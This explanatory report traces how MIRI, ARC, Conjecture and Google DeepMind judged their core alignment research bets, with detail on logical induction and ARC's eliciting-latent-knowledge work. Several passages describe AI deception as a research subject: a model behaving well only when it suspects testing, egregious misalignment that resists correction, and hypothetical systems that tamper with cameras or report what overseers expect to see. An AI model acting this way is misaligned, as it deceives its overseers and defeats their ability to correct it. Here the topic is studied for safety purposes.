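# How MIRI, ARC, Conjecture and Google DeepMind decided whether their main alignment research bets had failed

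## What a core research bet is and how its failure can show

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, until its outputs score well. A good score doesn't show why the outputs are good. A system that acts honestly only when it suspects a test can score as well as one that is always honest. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example. The AI company Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behavior in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0% on its existing tests. Its researchers then weakened the model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. If a system were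 more capable than people, tests could fail to reveal its aims until nobody could correct them.

Nobody knows how to solve the whole alignment problem, so research groups choose a part of it. A core research bet is a line of research that takes most of a team's effort because success there is expected to solve or unlock most of the problem. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) argues that the field needs larger portfolios of bets, but the company chose a single unifying agenda because it had little money. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, gave a different reason for such a bet in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Most alignment methods rely on assumptions that could fail together, and he put the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. Research that would still work in that case is therefore valuable even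 if it is unlikely to succeed. He gave his organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimated that its work would still reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

By this reasoning, a team can be right to start a project that it expects to fail. Christiano also acknowledged one of the main arguments against his choice, that existing methods may be good enough in principle and the danger may come from using them carelessly. In that case, researchers should work on that problem instead. Either way, a team that makes a long-odds bet needs a way to tell when it has failed.

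### The four organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000. Its researchers first worked on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should form beliefs, make decisions and trust its successors. In 2017 they began a mostly unpublished program, called the 2017 research directions, to find foundations for alignable AI that do not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train today's neural networks. MIRI (2020) expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. Yudkowsky and the executive director, Nate Soares, made the judgment that decided the program's fate.

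The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021. He returned as executive director in 2026, with Jacob Hilton as vice president of research. ARC first worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the answer. It now pursues that agenda through heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of why a network behaves as it does. These explanations are weaker than proofs and open to revision.

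Conjecture, a London company, started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. It had venture capital funding, but the founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, kept complete control (Conjecture, 2022). In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) counted a staff of 20. The company's first program combined research on language models with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behavior by its internal computations. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) announced its replacement, a proposal to build AI systems that reason in bounded, human-like steps that people can follow. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing.

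Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Its mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, is the only one of the four groups that works inside a large AI developer. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Through much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active components, in the hope that each component is a concept people can understand. The team says it made the decision to change course itself.

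### Five signals against a bet

A missed internal milestone is a result that a team expected by a certain time and did not get. A miss is stronger evidence if someone wrote the expectation down beforehand, since a vague hope can be reinterpreted to fit almost any outcome. Even a clear miss gives little information about its cause. When MIRI gave up its 2017 program, Soares could not tell whether the problem was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself.

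A counterexample is a described situation, possibly hypothetical, in which a proposed alignment method would fail. Producing one takes very little effort because nobody has to build the system first. ARC rejects an algorithm if its researchers can describe any plausible way it would eventually fail, which lets them discard most candidates on paper. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss strategies that work because real networks have some convenient structure that the worst imaginable network lacks. A counterexample also rules out only one proposal, so the problem still needs solving and the research bet may still be viable.

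Researchers need an experiment to show that a new method has lost to a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same task. The new method loses if it does no better. Google DeepMind's team, for instance, had predicted that a classifier built on the components of a sparse autoencoder would handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. Such a comparison needs a proxy task, an objective task on current models whose result researchers treat as evidence of progress toward a goal they cannot yet test. A poorly chosen task can mislead them. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score perfectly on the wrong benchmark but miss strategic deception. A method can also lose at one task and still be good at another, so a single loss rarely settles whether a whole line of research has failed.

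AI timelines are estimates of how soon AI systems will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, a level that researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A shorter timeline leaves less time for a research idea to succeed, without making the idea less plausible. Fifteen years of mathematics may be an excellent plan if AGI is thirty years away but a poor one if it is five years away. In practice, shorter timelines are hard to separate from slow progress as a sign of failure, because both lead to the same decision. In 2020, MIRI judged that it was moving too slowly given how far off AGI might be. This could mean that the work had gone worse than hoped, that AGI had come to seem nearer, or both. The Google DeepMind team wants research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, but says it would want tight feedback even if AGI were twenty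 years away.

Pressure from funders or departing staff is the least direct sign that a bet has failed. A donor who withdraws or a researcher who resigns may have seen a flaw in the idea or may prefer other work, and outsiders seldom learn which. Departures can also follow a decision to change direction. Some MIRI staff left in 2020 because the institute was turning away from research that suited them. Funders can also slow a program without asking anyone to drop it. Conjecture reported that it had spent a few months making its research legible to funders, and that this slowed the research.

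### Four verdicts

A team that stops a line of research may have reached any of several conclusions about it, and the differences between them matter to anyone who might continue the work.

The harshest conclusion is that the idea is false because a claim the bet depends on does not hold. ARC's present program, for example, depends on two claims, according to Christiano: every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable. A behavior that had no good explanation even in principle would refute the first claim. The second could be false even if the first were true, if finding the explanations took far more resources than training the networks. Christiano thinks the first claim is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds.

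An idea can instead be sound but too slow. This was part of MIRI's reasoning in 2020, and many of its staff, including Soares, kept some hope in the underlying theory. But Soares also left open the possibility that the theory was flawed, so MIRI's verdict is not a pure example of this kind of failure.

A technique may also be useful but not worth the effort it takes. A lab may then deprioritise it, which means moving staff and effort off it without claiming that it is worthless. Google DeepMind's researchers still rate sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but they no longer believe the tool deserves the field's level of investment.

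The remaining verdict is that the bet was stated too vaguely to test. No experiment can then show that it failed, and a team may continue for years or stop within months with equally little evidence for its decision. Conjecture's founding agenda partly had this fault. It proposed "new frames" for reasoning about language models and a more pluralist study of alignment, and gave reasons for each, but named no result whose absence would end the work. When the company reviewed its progress, it resorted to judging its results by whether they make people say "woah, that really works". Christiano, by contrast, described ARC in 2026 as now pursuing a specific and falsifiable bet, and thought that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

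### Dates and outcomes

The table gives the date each organization made its doubt or decision public. Each had changed its mind privately before then, but how long before is unknown.

| Bet | Start | First public doubt | Decision | Verdict in the organization's own words | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: 2017 research directions | 2017 | December 2019 | December 2020 | "largely failed" | None at first; later, policy work |
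| *Returning to ARC*: ELK, then heuristic explanations | 2021 | 2021, as counterexamples to its own proposals | None to stop; renewed in 2026 | "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" | None |
| Conjecture: first research program | March 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 | most efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" | Cognitive emulation, February 2023 |
| Google DeepMind: reverse-engineering, with sparse autoencoders | 2024, for the autoencoders | 2025 | 2025 | autoencoders "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment" | Pragmatic interpretability, measured on proxy tasks |

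The rows in the table are not quite alike. MIRI's 2017 research directions were its largest focus, but it ran many other programs too. Conjecture's first program was closer to a portfolio than a single bet, and the company arguably made its first core bet only in February 2023, when it called cognitive emulation its "new primary safety proposal". Google DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders concerned one technique, while its change of goal concerned everything the team did. Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and does not claim that it is useless or should stop. ARC is included for comparison because its researchers have discarded many proposals without giving up the aim those proposals served.

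### Limits of the evidence

Nearly everything public about these decisions comes from the same researchers who chose the bets, carried them out and judged them, and they usually had a second purpose in writing. Christiano was recruiting when he described ARC's prospects. The Google DeepMind team was urging other researchers to follow its example, and Conjecture had more than nine vacancies to fill when it published its retrospective. A harsh verdict on one's own work is more believable than praise because it runs against the writer's interest, but its harshness also depends on the standard used. Conjecture measured eight months of work against the goal of solving alignment on short timelines, a standard that hardly any research group would have met.

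Secrecy also limits the evidence, more for some organizations than others. MIRI kept most of its research undisclosed by default and warned that what it published was unrepresentative. Outsiders can therefore learn when the 2017 program ended and what reasons Soares gave, but they cannot examine the results that disappointed him or judge whether another team would have continued. Conjecture also made non-disclosure its default, and its *Cognitive Emulation* withheld most technical details on the ground that other developers were racing to build powerful AI. ARC and Google DeepMind have published far more of their technical work, so outsiders can check at least some of their reasons against the research itself.

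## 2014 to 2020: MIRI starts a private research program and gives it up

MIRI published its first technical research agenda, on agent foundations, in 2014. MIRI later recalled that Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein drafted it when they were the institute's only full-time researchers.

Textbook models of a rational agent treat the agent as separate from the world. The agent takes in observations, sends out actions, and has as much time as it needs to compare every possible environment. These models do not fit a real AI system, which is a physical part of the world it reasons about. MIRI calls this condition embedded agency. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) listed the difficulties: such a system is smaller than its environment, must reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other.

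In 2017 MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted the open problems into four groups, which MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists. Decision theory covers how an agent can evaluate actions it will not take when its own choice is one of the facts it is modelling. Work on embedded world-models is about how a system can represent a world larger than itself. Robust delegation covers when a person or an AI system can trust another system, such as a successor, with a task. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own.

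Soares described the aim of working on these problems as "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. MIRI did not expect the solutions to tell engineers how to build a safe system. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before having calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Progress toward deconfusion is hard to measure because outsiders cannot observe whether a researcher has become less confused. The clearest exception is logical induction, a 2016 result with definitions and proofs.

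### Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why the ideal reasoner of ordinary probability theory can never be unsure about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. But probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in formal logic any statement implies a true one. The claim about pi must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which makes it certain. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the opposite claim certain.

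No real reasoner has worked out everything that follows from what it knows. A computer program has to act before it can do so, and it may need to predict the output of another program that it has no time to run. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Later writers proposed applying the rule only once the reasoner has a proof that A implies B, but this did not settle how probable B should be before then.

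Garrabrant and his colleagues treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are programs that read each day's prices and place orders.

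*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, states the central definition most clearly. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. "Possible" here means consistent with what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

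An example shows how much follows from this one condition. Suppose that a program will output a single number. The claims that the number is 0 and that it is 1 cannot both be true. If the reasoner prices each claim at 70 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.40 and will never owe more than $1. The trader makes at least 40 cents without running the program. One such profit is finite, so it does not count as exploitation. But if the reasoner repeated the mistake for one program after another, the trader's gains would have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making the mistake, even for programs whose output nobody has yet computed.

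Similar arguments rule out other errors. If the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 20 cents as n grew, a trader could sell these shares for 20 cents each and pay out a dollar on about one in ten. If the price of some sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so each price has to settle down.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Garrabrant and his colleagues had collected twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have, many of them from earlier writers. They designed their reasoner to have only two, that a computer can calculate its probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and the other ten followed. One of those ten bears directly on MIRI's interest in successors, since a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present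 ones without running into the paradoxes of self-reference.

The paper also states the limits of its result. The algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently and has no way of choosing what to think about. Its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. In the example of the two claims, the reasoner may misjudge any finite number of programs before it stops making such errors. Garrabrant and his colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also noted that the way their reasoner updates its beliefs is not very transparent, which is a drawback for research meant to produce AI that people can understand. The theory covers a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics but not its goals, so it gives no method for making an AI system have the goals its developers want.

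MIRI still had reason to count logical induction as a success. Each year the institute scored its progress in several areas from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the area that includes logical uncertainty a 5 for both 2015 and 2016. Soares pointed out that working machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction and that it was never meant for them. It provided a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. That is a fair standard for a piece of mathematics, but it is little help in judging the research bet because it doesn't show how many such results alignment would take.

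### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In July 2016, before the logical induction paper was out, MIRI announced a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", in *New paper* (2016). It covered eight research areas, and MIRI expected to spend about half of its time on it. MIRI (2016) named Jessica Taylor to lead the agenda, which she had written with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. Soares said the new agenda came about because researchers with their own views of the problem had arrived, and he denied that it was a shift in the institute's strategy.

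The agenda started from a gloomier assumption than agent foundations. In a reply to questions about its fundraising, MIRI described a scenario in which AGI arrived soon, built with technology not much more principled than today's deep learning, and alignment researchers had to work with what they had. Outsiders disagreed about the change. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supported MIRI, saw the agenda as one reason to think that MIRI's research might improve. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) called the move a mistake, but found it smaller than announced, since most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations.

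The agenda stopped being a priority within about a year, possibly because its researchers left. However, MIRI's April 2017 strategy post mentions no departures and does not announce the end of the agenda. The post's general argument even favors the agenda, because senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner, which made it more likely that AGI would resemble current machine learning.

The progress scores in the same post are less encouraging. MIRI classed most of the agenda's research under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted a 3 in each for 2016, but scored the actual progress at 1 and 2, and it predicted only a 1 in each for 2017. Taylor had recently been working with two colleagues on a different question, how an idealized method of prediction could produce misaligned agents inside itself. MIRI considered that question closest to agent foundations.

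The departures became public in the summer. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links a shift in research priorities to the arrival of four full-time researchers and the departure of LaVictoire and Taylor. MIRI's review of 2017, published in November 2018, adds that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda also because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than those of its other agendas. The review's section on spending mentions that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

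The departures therefore probably contributed to MIRI's decision, but they do not fully explain it. Progress had fallen short of written predictions before MIRI announced that anyone was leaving, and the institute later gave tractability as its reason. The researchers may also have left partly because the work was going slowly, but MIRI did not explain in its posts why they left. MIRI deprioritised the problems but continued to call them highly important, and it never declared that the agenda had failed.

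### The 2017 research directions

The program that replaced it in MIRI's plans began as some new lines of safety research, which the institute described in April 2017 as very preliminary. MIRI said it would keep them private at least until late that year, and planned to review them in the fall and decide how much effort they deserved. By December it was hiring software engineers and hoped to add about ten research staff within two years. MIRI (2017) warned donors in a footnote that "experiment" means most of what one tries does not work.

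Soares gave the fullest public description of the private research in November 2018. The directions came from separate ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had developed, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. The most ambitious aim was to find new low-level foundations for optimization, the basic process by which a computer searches for something that scores well on a given measure. When a neural network is optimized by gradient descent, nobody designs the machinery that forms inside it, and people may not understand that machinery.

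Soares illustrated the danger with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced humans, who have goals of their own and sometimes use birth control to pursue them. A powerful AI system trained toward one target could likewise end up internally aiming at another. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent that would let people see and choose what the resulting system aimed at. The method did not have to match gradient descent in speed or cost.

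The second aim was to work out parts of cognition that would be transparent by design. Early AI programs were readable because programmers wrote their rules by hand in explicit symbols, but these programs could do little. Neural networks can do far more, but their reasoning is spread across huge numbers of values with no evident meaning. MIRI hoped to find forms of thinking that people could follow but that didn't rely on handwritten rules. The third aim was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software.

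The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They built software to test their intuitions, not to compete with existing AI, and Soares said the algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He said the work might help answer, for example, whether there is a reliable way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer.

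This was a core research bet, because some of the staff hoped that it might open a way to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems, at least for AI systems that carry out limited tasks. In the path to success that MIRI described as most likely in December 2017, the leading AI developers would choose designs that were easy to understand. They would have to do so early on, because MIRI did not think that most kinds of AGI could be made safe afterwards without years of delay. The research had to produce a workable alternative, and the developers then had to prefer it to the methods that were already working for them.

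In 2018, Soares wrote, "None of us expect this research to die soon." He thought MIRI now understood the research area well enough to hire good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare type of mathematician. But he conceded that the evidence for progress came mostly from abstract arguments and little from demonstrations. Researchers at MIRI had ideas about which short-term achievements would show that they were on the right path, but Soares did not list any.

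### What outsiders could no longer check

In the same update, Soares explained a new policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason MIRI kept its research private was that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two examples from mathematics to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot exceed what the user expects. It makes a computation more trustworthy but not faster, so there is no harm in publishing it. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. A theory of alignable optimization might resemble either one, and it could take years to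 find out which.

The other reasons were about working conditions. Soares reported that researchers held back from whole areas of thought when they knew they would have to share their ideas, and thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted outsiders would gain much from half-finished insights. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism became widely useful only after James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

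He also acknowledged that keeping research private would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, for outside scientists to give useful feedback, and for donors to know whether the work deserved support. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

Outsiders could evaluate logical induction more easily than MIRI's 2017 research directions. Any competent mathematician can check the proofs of logical induction, and anyone who doubts that the theory matters for AI can point to the limitations its inventors acknowledged. For the 2017 directions, outsiders had only three broad themes, the name of a programming language and Soares's impressions. Soares wrote, for example, that during this work he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, a well-known part of the 2014 agenda. The problem is how an AI system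 can justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way, given that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own reliability. A solution would have been strong evidence that the new program was productive, but Soares had not yet published it and said the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

MIRI still had some internal checks. Soares told prospective engineers that they would get clear feedback, like the feedback a programmer gets from a compiler or a mathematician gets from a proof. But a correct program can still be irrelevant to alignment, and the people best placed to judge its relevance were the ones who had thought of the ideas.

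It is debatable how much MIRI lost by not publishing, because its earlier papers had attracted little useful criticism. Soares said that people who had read them often misunderstood the motivation behind them, and the 2018 reviewer found MIRI's research so abstract that its quality was hard to judge independently. Even if MIRI had published, critics might not have spotted the problem in 2018, but other researchers would at least have had a record to examine afterwards.

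The policy also stopped MIRI from extending its public scoring to its private research. The predictions and scores for 2017 covered only public research. MIRI published no expected results that anyone could later use to judge the private work, which soon became its largest focus.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

The first public sign of trouble came in a December 2019 fundraising post, in which Soares said that the year's progress had been slower than expected but steady (MIRI 2019). He felt less confused each week. As an example, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had hoped such insights would already have led to exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment, and he was disappointed that so much time had gone into repairing his own frameworks instead.

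He was still optimistic. He wrote that research of this kind can go for years between large results, and that he expected some "reasonably soon". MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, a ninth was about to bring the research team to 20, and it expected to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

Soares admitted that he had missed a milestone, but the miss did not change the plans. This may be partly because the milestone was vague. He had expected "more exciting results sooner" but had not said which results or by when, so a year without them could count as a delay rather than a failure. His other evidence, a growing sense of clarity, was equally consistent with a program about to succeed and one whose researchers would keep clearing up confusions without producing useful results. Only concrete results could have shown which kind of program it was.

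Twelve months later the results had still not come. In its December 2020 update MIRI reported limited progress, and Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He defined this as meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on the work. This describes two people's expectations, which is a weaker claim than saying the idea was wrong.

Soares said the research was moving too slowly, and that a team that won't finish before the first AGI systems arrive should look for work with a real chance of influencing them. He didn't estimate when that would be. The only figure MIRI had published was a loose one from 2017, when its staff collectively still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving before 2035, so it is unclear how much Soares's own timeline had changed since the program began. He said his view of how hard the alignment problem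 is also influenced his judgment.

This reason is in some tension with the program's secrecy. Soares had argued in 2018 that the danger of helping AI developers matters less if AGI is close, because they would have little time to build on MIRI's discoveries. The nondisclosure policy was therefore partly a precaution in case AGI was far away, but MIRI abandoned the program because there might not be enough time. The two positions are compatible, since Soares was unsure about timelines and did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. But if time was as short as he feared in 2020, MIRI had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy for a smaller benefit than it had allowed for.

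Soares could not tell the three possible causes apart, but they have different implications for anyone who might resume the work. If MIRI had executed a good plan badly, another team could start from the same ideas and do better. If the domain was simply very hard, a larger team or more time might be enough. If the theory was flawed, further effort would be wasted.

Researchers usually separate these explanations by letting other people try. A second group working from the same theory might succeed, which would suggest the problem was MIRI's execution, or get stuck in the same place, which would suggest the problem was the domain or the theory. A critic might also find the flaw by reading the work. MIRI kept the work private for three years, so outsiders could do neither. Soares had expected the policy to deprive MIRI of useful feedback, and that lack of feedback was probably one reason his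 final verdict was uncertain.

The pandemic may have hastened the decision. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its staff out of Berkeley to more rural places, where some researchers lived and worked together. MIRI's impression, for which it gave no measurements, was that they then ran more experiments on the most important questions, got answers faster and changed course more often. It described the turn away from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes. If that is right, the way the team worked before the move was part of the reason it took so long to recognize the failure.

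### What the statement covered and what the staff did next

In a short summary on the forum LessWrong, MIRI applied the words "largely failed" specifically to the "new research directions" it had begun in 2017, not to agent foundations or to everything it had done since 2014.

In its full December update, MIRI presented new work in the agent foundations tradition as the most interesting research it had published that year. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without taking the boundary between an agent and its environment for granted. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski writes that he lost his job when MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team that year.

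The misreading has some basis, because the two programs were closely related. Soares wrote in 2018 that the new directions approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by them either. If the flaw was in the underlying theory, it might have affected ideas that the programs shared. Soares did not say that it had, and a failure to build new foundations for optimization would not invalidate the theorems about logical inductors.

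After the decision, some of the program's staff left MIRI, some stayed and turned to different experiments, and others kept trying to rescue the 2017 directions. MIRI thought a rescue might be possible if it could find and correct mistakes in its approach. Soares and Yudkowsky did not make this their own priority, because it would take time from the search for a better plan.

MIRI had no new research plan yet. It considered hosting a range of unrelated approaches, exploring for a while and then committing to an entirely new one, or carrying some of the old theory forward in a different form. It ruled out joining the rest of the field because its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups. By 2024, it had moved its main effort to public communication and policy (MIRI, 2024).

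## 2021 to 2022: ARC uses counterexamples to reject its own proposals

ARC began in 2021, the year after MIRI gave up its private program. Like MIRI, it did theoretical work, but it published its unfinished proposals along with the reasons it expected each one to fail. It later paid people outside ARC to look for better proposals.

ARC's founder, Christiano, had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He had already found limits in an earlier bet.

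### Iterated amplification

That bet was iterated amplification, a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge unaided. AI assistants help a person evaluate a plan, for example by pointing out consequences the person has missed. To keep the assistants trustworthy, developers train them only on tasks that can be split into smaller and smaller subtasks until a human can check the smallest ones directly. People then use these assistants to help train more capable ones, and repeat the process.

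Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, described a way amplification could fail. Suppose an AI system watches an enormous number of videos, and gradient descent gives it a good internal model of the physical world. The system can then predict things that no camera shows, such as what program is running on a computer. Finding that model took far more computation than the system can do while answering any one question, so it may be impossible to divide the search among assistants. Developers who refuse to use the model lose out to competitors who use it, but those who use it may approve a plan in which a computer out of view takes over the cameras and makes them show reassuring, false footage. Amplification doesn't give the developers access to what the system has learned about that computer.

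In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano what had changed his mind. People had raised much the same objection years earlier, when they asked how the method could translate between two languages with helpers who knew only one of them. Christiano remembered discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought the learning itself might happen inside the tree of subtasks. Until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes. He also said he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and he denied that he was returning to theory because he had just discovered that the algorithms weren't ready.

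No single counterexample ended this bet. Christiano had a story about how amplification could fail by the time he finished writing up an early version of it, but he still hoped to repair it. He noted that there is no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it. He demoted amplification more than he rejected it, since it remained one component of ARC's later plans.

### Proposing an algorithm and imagining its failure

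Christiano wanted to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most methods for preventing this depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as how the networks generalize and how they change as they grow. He looked instead for a training algorithm that would work whatever those facts turned out to be.

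He alternates between proposing an alignment algorithm that might work and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or is too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. One such story rules the algorithm out, even if the events in it are unlikely. He then repairs the algorithm or looks for another. If he can't think of a story, he fills in more details of the algorithm, which makes failures easier to find. An algorithm that is fully precise and still has no failure story is ready for someone to build and test.

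The failure stories also have to hold up when examined. Christiano gave the example of imitative generalization, his attempt to fix the problem with amplification. Gradient descent normally searches through models of the world that people can't understand, whereas imitative generalization searches for changes to people's own understanding that would let them predict equally well. In Christiano's first failure story, the AI simulated the world atom by atom, and nothing in the search favored explaining how the atoms related to anything people care about. He then noticed a contradiction, since a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But the same problem arose when he supposed that the AI used a rougher model whose concepts were still alien to people, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

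Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. He admitted that this estimate rested largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that egregious misalignment seems like the kind of failure that competent designers should be able to avoid. A commenter objected that such misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody could yet write down a design that avoids it. Christiano compared the failure to a computer that starts sending a stranger every keystroke after its owner opens a malicious compressed file. Carelessly written software may well do this by default, but good programmers can prevent it whatever the facts about compression are. The comparison explains why he thought a solution might exist, but it does not answer the commenter's point that nobody yet knows how to design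 an AI that avoids the failure.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC applied the procedure to ELK, the problem that amplification had left open. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem using an imaginary building that guards a diamond.

The building has a camera and many anti-theft devices, which are too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is a predictor, a neural network that uses the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. The system searches through possible sequences, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good to them.

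Some sequences may look good on camera even though the diamond is gone. A screen in front of the camera might show a picture of it, or a convincing fake might take its place. More cameras would help for a while, but a powerful search could find plans that get around them too. The predictor seems to have the missing information, since it could hardly forecast the footage from a tampered camera unless its calculations somehow reflected the tampering. If the owner could get a true answer from the predictor about whether the diamond was still in the room, he could reject the bad plans without understanding how they worked.

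Developers might therefore attach a second part, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on questions whose answers people know, such as questions about situations in which a weak AI operates the building and any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope the reporter stays honest in situations people can't judge.

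To show why this hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that the predictor and the human each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Given the values of some variables, a Bayes net yields probabilities for the rest. The two networks use different variables. The human's may have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's may have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

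Training could produce a reporter that is a direct translator, which searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories that location belongs to. It could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters give different answers to "Is the diamond still in the room?" only in cases that people cannot check.

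| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people supply the right answer for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on questions that people have answered. If those answers are all correct, neither reporter makes any errors, so nothing in the data favors the honest one. If people make mistakes, the data favor the human simulator, which reproduces them. An owner who trusted a human simulator would again have a system that gets good ratings by fooling him.

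### Attempts to fix the data

ARC framed its search for a solution as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the method fails. To win, the breaker has to show that the system understood a straightforward question and gave a clearly wrong answer despite knowing the correct one. This rule let ARC avoid arguing about what knowledge is, because a camera system that predicts the effects of a theft but denies that the theft happened knows about it under almost any definition.

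The builder first proposed finding training examples on which the two reporters would give different answers. A trusted person could operate the building and try to fool other people who see only the footage and the actions. The operator would then label the examples, since they planned the tampering and know what happened. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of and the operator exploits one, an observer may never think to check it. A reporter that copies the observer would then give the wrong answer, and training would penalize it.

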